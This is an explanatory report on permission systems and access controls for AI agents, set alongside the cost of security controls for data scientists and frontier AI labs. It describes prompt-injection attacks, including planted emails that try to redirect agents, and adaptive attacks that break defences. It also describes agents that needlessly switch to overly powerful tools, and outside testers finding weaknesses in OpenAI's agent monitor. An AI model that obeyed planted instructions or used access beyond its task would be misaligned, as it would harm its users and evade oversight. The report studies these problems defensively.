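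NIST's blog post, which draws on the comments, is more definite. It says organisations should treat agents as separate entities, with their own identifiers, credentials and tightly scoped permissions. That goes against lending an agent the user's login, though a user could still delegate part of their access. The post also warns that agents work faster than people and may try many routes to a goal, so an agent could do more damage than an employee with the same permissions.

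### Experiments with permission systems

The main experiments test whether limits of this kind stop attacks while letting agents do their work. *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that both matter, because a defence could stop attacks by preventing an agent from doing anything.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that blocks any action its rules don't allow and can update those rules as a task's needs become clear. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a particular email requests. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post messages. A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, compares the old rules with the new ones. It applies any change that only narrows the agent's permissions and requires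 approval for any change that widens them. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the system blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, it cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with a simulated user who approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo widened permissions and so needed approval.

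The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is easier to mislead than its successors. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. The relative improvement is similar to that with GPT-4o, but the absolute benefit is much smaller. A company that already uses a robust model should expect the smaller benefit.

Progent in effect grants access in stages, so it suits exploratory data science. An agent investigating customer churn could start with the customer table and request the complaints table when it finds a reason to.

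*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services such as Gmail already define. It calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve them. The agent never holds the user's real token. If a planted email causes the agent to try to delete messages during a simple summary task, the agent has to request permission to delete, and the user sees an unexpected request. MiniScope cannot stop an attack that stays within the approved scope, such as one that makes the agent open a different message.

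The calculation added between 1 and 6 per cent to the time an agent took. In the most complex tasks, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the permissions. The language model also tended to grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success and used a language model to generate the requests, so their results show that the calculation adds little time but not that it prevents harm.

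They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when connecting to other services with those that each connection's tools needed. Six connections requested more than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the interface described the connection as read-only. The manager in the example could therefore have approved a summarising agent and unknowingly given it the power to delete the mailbox. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found a wider gap of this kind, with sizable shortcomings in usability, transparency and user control.

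Limiting an AI agent's permissions by role removes much less excess access than limiting them by task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, wrote tasks for six departments of an invented company and labelled which of 15 permissions each task needed. The measure of exposure gave more weight to permissions whose misuse would do more harm. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure created by granting every permission. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4 per cent.

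The system removed at least one needed permission in 21 per cent of the 100 test tasks, so it missed the target of below 10 per cent that Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced that share to 11 per cent but granted unnecessary permissions in 42 per cent of tasks, against 23 per cent for the small model. The 84.4 per cent figure also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, so it somewhat overstates the result. An attacker who could alter a task's description could also obtain wider permissions.

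Agents can misuse broad permissions even without an attacker. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by overwriting the database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and many models then switched to a powerful one.

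Labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks that a model finished without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. Nearly half of the tasks still either failed or involved a tool the agent did not need. A manager's agent with equal access might well delete and recreate a calendar because the edit function was briefly unavailable. Labels are easy to add, but they do not replace removing the powerful tools.

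Benchmarks may also miss permissions that a defence leaves open. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the defence never has to rule on the dangerous call, and the attack counts as a failure either way. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore offered the unneeded calls to five defences directly, using AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible action affecting only the user to 27 for an irreversible one involving money or other people. The score is

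weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allows ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls

Suppose the rent task has two unneeded calls, a check of the account balance (weight 1) and a payment to the attacker (weight 27). A defence that blocks only the balance check leaves 27/28, or 96 per cent, of the dangerous access open, while one that blocks only the payment leaves 4 per cent open. An unweighted count would give both defences 50 per cent.

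The five defences, which included Progent and the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, left very different amounts of access open. Two scored almost the same on this measure, but agents under the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks. Tighter access therefore does not have to make agents less useful, and a company that chooses a defence by attack success alone could pick one that is no safer and blocks far more legitimate work.

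*INFUSE* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against permission systems. It adapted Progent and another system, CaMeL, to agents that work through a command line, and tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither system reduced attack success by a distinguishable amount, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own versions of them. The only added defence that gave a measurable improvement was one that trains the model itself to resist planted instructions. A likely explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so rules about tools and their settings restrict little. This matters for data science because a coding agent in a notebook is much closer to a command-line agent than to one using a mail service with a separate function for each action. A closed environment with few files and no outside connection would probably protect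 such an agent better.

| Study | Test | Result of the limits | Cost to users or legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | Attack success 39.9% without, 1.0% with | Completion about unchanged; 6% of rule changes need approval |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB | Attack success 70.3% without, 3.9% with | Completion about unchanged |
| Zhu and colleagues | Generated requests for ten real applications | Fewer permissions; no test of attacks | 1–6% more time; frequent confirmations |
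| Noyan | 100 tasks at an invented company | 84.4% less exposure; no test of attacks | 21% of tasks lack a permission they need |
| Mellafe Zuvic | 77 unauthorised calls | None allowed | None of ten legitimate calls refused |
| *INFUSE* | Command-line agents, 200 combinations | No distinguishable reduction in attack success | Completion recorded for only some models |

### Approvals

Most of these systems ask a person to approve wider access, so they depend on the person paying attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Progent's confirmation rate of 6 per cent is a share of rule changes rather than requests, so it is not comparable with MiniScope's.

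NIST's post warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends human checks only for actions with serious consequences. Federal officials disagreed at the October conference. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies have enough staff to be involved at every step and preferred tight permissions with continuous monitoring. Tight permissions make human checks more useful, because a manager who sees one request a week is more likely to notice when a summarising agent requests permission to send mail.

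### Attackers who adapt

Early tests of agents measured resistance to attacks that researchers had written in advance. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed that such tests can overstate an agent's resistance. The agent tested used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of late 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, which succeeded in 81 per cent of the tasks they had held back for testing. In a separate test of five harmful tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

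Attackers still have the advantage against newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though failure rates differed sharply. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used cooperating AI agents that exchange notes instead of human attackers, and concluded that even the most robust models remain vulnerable. More capable models were also better at running such attacks.

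These results are about models and do not directly test access limits. A model that usually ignores planted instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a mail agent without permission to send cannot forward the salary reviews even if the email persuades it to try. A company should therefore set an agent's permissions on the assumption that an attacker will eventually mislead the model.

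The software that sets an agent's permissions can itself have weaknesses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers broke most of twelve published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent, by designing attacks for them. The original tests of most of the twelve had found almost no successful attacks. Those defences worked on the text or the model, not on the agent's actions. The paper still calls confidence in action limits premature, because their test results also come mainly from attacks that existed before the defence did.

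Progent uses a fixed check to enforce its rules, but a language model writes those rules and a person may approve them, so an attacker can try to mislead the model or the person. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed to do this, with a simulated user who approved everything, and attack success rose only marginally. They were testing their own system, so the result needs confirmation from others trying to break it. *RATION* (2026) tested another access-control system on a harder benchmark than AgentDojo, using attacks that adapted to the defence, and some of the attacks succeeded.

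Even a success rate of 1 per cent may be too high when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each planted email had an independent 1 per cent chance, an attacker who sent 25 would have about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure may be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a rule that blocks one email will probably block similar ones. The benchmark percentages describe a single attempt, but a manager's mailbox receives messages every day.

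The tasks in these experiments are also short. The rent task takes three tool calls, and Parkinson and colleagues stopped each run after five turns. Zhou and Zhang describe failures that occur in longer work. A helper agent carries on after the main agent has changed its plan, a message waits in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval for it, or a saved copy of a file remains after the right to read the original has ended. An agent that works through a company's customer data for a day would meet all of these, and a check that was correct when the agent made the call could be wrong by the time the call takes effect. Permissions that expire after minutes would limit the damage, but they would also interrupt the long analyses that data scientists most want agents for.

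## What controls cost in speed and openness

A data scientist whose permission expires halfway through an analysis may copy the data to a personal laptop and carry on, whereas an AI agent stops. Controls on people can therefore do harm beyond the hours they take up, and they can also discourage people from starting a project or talking to an outside colleague. Hardly any organisation measures these effects, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, stated waiting times and companies' own accounts.

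### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The decision depended mainly on the burdens and benefits of compliance for the employee, and on what the employee thought these were for the company. The researchers compare willingness to comply to a financial budget. Each rule uses up some of it, and past a certain threshold compliance declines. They conclude that a company should find this threshold, try to raise it, and spend the budget on the rules that matter most.

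If the telephone company makes its churn analyst change passwords every month, fill in a form for each table and work through a slow remote desktop, the analyst may put up with all three and then break a more important rule, the one against keeping customer records on a laptop. Under this theory, the burden of a new control depends on how many others are already in force, and adding one can make the others less effective. The invented remote desktop example counted only the analysts' hours, so it left out this effect.

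The idea is plausible, but it rests on only seventeen interviews, and nobody can say how large a person's budget is or how much of it a given rule uses. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they had not complied, and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work as the main reason. People explaining why they broke a rule have a motive to blame the rule, so the interviews probably overstate this conflict. Demjaha, Parkin and Pym, in *The boundedly rational employee*, add that employees choose how to comply, with little time to work out the best way. An analyst told to protect a data extract might give the file a weak password and consider the job done.

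None of this research is specifically about data scientists. They may be no quicker than other people to work around a control, but they can write a script to get round one that would stop most office staff.

### The Alan Turing Institute's tiers

Secure research environments, closed computing environments where analysts work on sensitive data that cannot leave without review, are the best-documented case of strict controls on analysts. Health services and statistical offices have run them for years. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) proposes a design that tightens the controls in steps. The group was based largely at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science.

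The design accounts for "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers evade a control to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to their own device. Arenas and colleagues argue that treating data as more sensitive than it is makes this more likely and also deters researchers from joining a project. They therefore want the strictness of the controls to closely match the sensitivity of the data.

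| Tier | Typical data | Software packages | Network and copying | Devices and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public data, or data that could be published without harm | Directly from the internet | Open internet, no limits on copying | Any device, anywhere |
| 2 | Personal data with names replaced by codes, if reviewers are confident that nobody can be identified | Internal copy of the public libraries, at most six weeks old | Access only through the institution's network; no internet inside; no copy and paste to the user's machine | Any device, anywhere |
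| 3 | Identifiable personal data | Approved packages only | Access only from a restricted network; otherwise as tier 2 | Managed devices, in a room with controlled entry |
| 4 | Data whose disclosure would endanger people, or that states may try to steal | Approved packages only | As tier 3 | Managed devices that stay in a high-security room; no phones |

A researcher in tier 2 can still install almost any package, because the environment keeps its own copy of the public libraries. That copy updates after a short delay, which gives others time to discover malicious code, but urgent security fixes go through at once. In tier 3, managers approve packages using measures such as the number of developers and users and how often updates appear, which is much quicker than reading the code. Anything else, including the researcher's own script, goes into a holding area, and the researcher can't access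 it until someone has reviewed it. The review could take minutes or weeks, depending on the reviewer.

To make casual copying inconvenient, researchers from tier 2 upwards see the data through a remote desktop with the shared clipboard switched off. The design also rules out ordinary command-line connections, because they make copying files so easy that a written ban on it would probably fail. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that no setting stops someone from capturing the screen with a script.

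The design classifies a "work package", meaning the data together with the planned analysis and expected results, rather than giving each dataset a permanent tier. If the churn analyst later wants to add the complaints table, that creates a new work package, and everyone who classified the first one must classify the second. This catches harmless tables that become sensitive when joined, which simpler rules based on the riskiest dataset miss. But it interrupts exploratory work just when the analyst has found something interesting.

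The people who choose the tier also have different interests. An organisation that supplies data hardly notices the research time lost to excessive controls, and researchers bear little of the risk of lax ones. From tier 2 upwards, the design therefore adds an independent referee. Referees are unpaid colleagues, as in academic peer review. Arenas et al. expect that building a pool of them will take time, and a programme manager can stand in until then.

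The step from tier 2 to tier 3 matters most for both productivity and risk. The telephone company's raw customer records would belong in tier 3, so the analyst would need a managed computer and a controlled room. Replacing names and phone numbers with codes would take modest work and might bring the extract down to tier 2, where the analyst could work much more freely, using any laptop from home through the institution's network. However, a person's pattern of calls can identify them without a name, so the referee might reasonably refuse the lower tier. The paper proposes a design and gives no figures for hours lost or breaches prevented, so its claim that excessive controls raise the risk rests on its authors' experience.

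### Waiting for access

The biggest delay often comes before the analyst enters the environment. Researchers usually submit their purpose and analysis plan for staff to review by hand. *ReLEAF* (2026), which proposes a faster system, puts the wait at "often months". *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, also says the process can be long and difficult.

*FedECA* (2023), a study of a method for comparing patients across institutions, lists how long other researchers should expect to wait for its clinical data. Yale University's data-sharing project takes about three months and then grants access for a year. Two other data holders take a few months, and a pancreatic cancer charity takes up to one month. Actual waits may be longer. A researcher who waits three months for a year's access is waiting for a fifth of the 15 months, though usually with other work to do.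 The delay does more harm when the answer is needed quickly, as when a telephone company wants to know which customers will leave after a price rise.

Approval of AI tools can be slow too. *After the Award* (2026) describes one researcher's request for a university's permission to use an AI workspace that the provider had already granted. After 18 days, the request had produced an automatic ticket but no substantive reply, and the university had still not answered when the paper appeared. This is one case, reported by the researcher who made the request, and it doesn't show how often such delays happen. It illustrates a delay with no security benefit, because nobody was assessing the risk while the request waited.

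Much of the waiting probably comes from queues, contracts and reviews, so an organisation could shorten it without loosening the technical controls. *ReLEAF* criticises these environments for making researchers plan an analysis before seeing the data, and for relying too heavily on their honesty once they are inside. The paper proposes "semi-trusted" access, in which the data's owner knows who the researchers are but does not examine their plans in detail beforehand. Algorithms and a review of the results protect the data instead. This suits exploration better, but the paper describes initial access only as "short", so it is hard to say how much time the change would save.

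### Security practice and delivery speed

The best-known research on whether security slows teams down concerns software development. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys thousands of software professionals about how often their teams release changes and how often those changes fail. In its 2021 report, the fastest and most dependable teams that also met their reliability targets were twice as likely to have built security into their development process. Its 2019 report found that teams needing approval from an outside body, such as a change board, were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

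These are correlations, and a well-funded team with good managers may both release quickly and take care of security without either causing the other. A company may also impose outside approval because a team was already slow and error-prone. The same people reported both the practices and the results, so an optimistic respondent would rate both highly. The surveys are good evidence that secure teams don't have to be slow, but weaker evidence that adding security would make a particular team faster.

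The two findings concern different controls. Automated tests that run with every change take little of a developer's attention, while an outside approval stops the work until someone replies. If the same holds for data science, a company would do better to scan notebooks automatically for passwords than to have a committee approve the notebooks. But DORA's results concern software releases, and a mistaken release is usually easier to reverse than a leak of customer records.

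### Ways to lower the cost

Just-in-time access removes the wait if the decision is quick enough. Stanford's medical school went some way towards this with Nero, a secure platform described in *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020). To explore hospital records with patients' identities removed, a researcher completes a data privacy attestation and connects from a laptop that meets the university's security requirements. The researcher then has a workspace, the usual tools and a way to share code with colleagues. The platform was also fast, and 660 of 725 standard queries that profile the database took less than 17 seconds each. These times don't include the wait for access, but a slow platform would give people a reason to work elsewhere.

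Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, lets analysts start work while they wait for access to the real records. According to *It does what it says on the tin*, researchers can use it to plan their study, learn how the data are organised and write code. For writing code, a file with the same variable names and types is enough. The churn analyst could have a working script ready on the day the approval arrives, but would still have to train the model on real customer records. Arenas and colleagues warn that artificial records made from personal data can still reveal something about real people, and they want an expert to check such records before anyone treats them as harmless.

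Pre-approved packages and ready-made connections save time on every project. In RStudio (2021), Gordon Shotwell, then lead data scientist at Socure, a company that builds fraud models for banks, recommends that security staff write a small package that connects to the database properly, so that data scientists don't each write their own connection. When the security team changes the login method, analysts only need to update the package. Shotwell also recommends pairing each restriction with something useful. For example, a server with no internet connection is annoying on its own, but it becomes a good place to work if it also offers read access to the data, a separate database for analysis and an offline store of packages.

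Restructuring the data can save more time than changing the server. In RStudio's example, a data scientist needs sales orders to find the most valuable customers, but the same database holds names, addresses and card numbers, so the security team is right to restrict it. Splitting the database lets the data scientist use the orders under ordinary controls while the card numbers stay under strict ones.

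These measures shift the burden from analysts to whoever builds and maintains the platform. That is worthwhile for a hospital with hundreds of researchers but may not be for a company with four. RStudio, which sells some of these tools, advises companies to buy them because a vendor has a stronger reason to maintain them. Arenas and colleagues reduce the work of building the platform by describing each environment in code, so that a script can create a fresh one for every project and delete it afterwards.

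### Speed at the frontier AI companies

Competition makes delays for security harder to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Some OpenAI employees who had raised security concerns with executives and the board also came away with the impression that keeping pace with Google and Anthropic came first. These are the views of people who were unhappy with the company's choices. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

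In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. This followed the Hacktron intrusion and the attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face in July. If the figure is right, the company had probably been postponing security work and then had to do it all at once, which took engineers away from other work.

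Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most visible case of a company giving up speed. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's other measures include moving more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that make models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect the weights from theft.

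Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese rivals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On those figures, if Chinese companies do not also slow down, the delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

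The six-week delay is a poor measure of how much security controls slow a company down. Anthropic has not said how much of the time goes to security and how much to alignment. Amodei also argues that the whole industry should slow down, so the delay is partly an end in itself. And protected systems only have to be built once, whereas the friction researchers face in using them will continue for years. Still, the delay suggests that a company can find it hard to add strong protection for weights while training at full speed.

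### Openness and the OpenAI dismissals

Controls on research secrets also limit who may talk to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the open culture of academic research, because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. A dispute at OpenAI that became public in October 2026 shows how a leak investigation can put that culture at risk.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI began an investigation and came to suspect three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing secrets about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages with the outsider to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

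OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised a conversation with the outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that the version of the proposal Greenblatt received contained no company secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

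The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI had good reason to investigate a leak of its model designs, and disappearing messages make such an investigation much harder. But the three worked on questions that required contact with outsiders, and Korbak was a named member of the team working with an outside evaluator. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is a dismissed employee's account of other people's feelings, but staff who are unsure what the rules allow may well avoid permitted conversations too.

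Part of the dispute concerns ordinary access control. Wang says the stated reason for the dismissal was repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that a request to remove that access had gone unanswered for nearly a year. Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. By Wang's account, removing the unneeded permission would have taken minutes and prevented the incident without hindering anyone's research.

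### Outside evaluators as insiders

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with outside auditors. Anthropic came close to doing so on 15 October, when it announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

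Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes. Under these rules, staff know what they may share, and Anthropic can protect particular assets without shutting out all outsiders.

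A separate review shows how much evidence secrecy can still keep from the public. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff so that it could estimate how far AI is speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

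McCandlish's reason is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every rival. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what to remove. METR's right to say what kinds of evidence are missing limits this problem, because readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Giving outsiders access can also improve security. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour and had found several new weaknesses. But each outsider's login is another account an attacker could steal, which is a good reason to keep the number of outsiders small and to have them work on the company's own computers.
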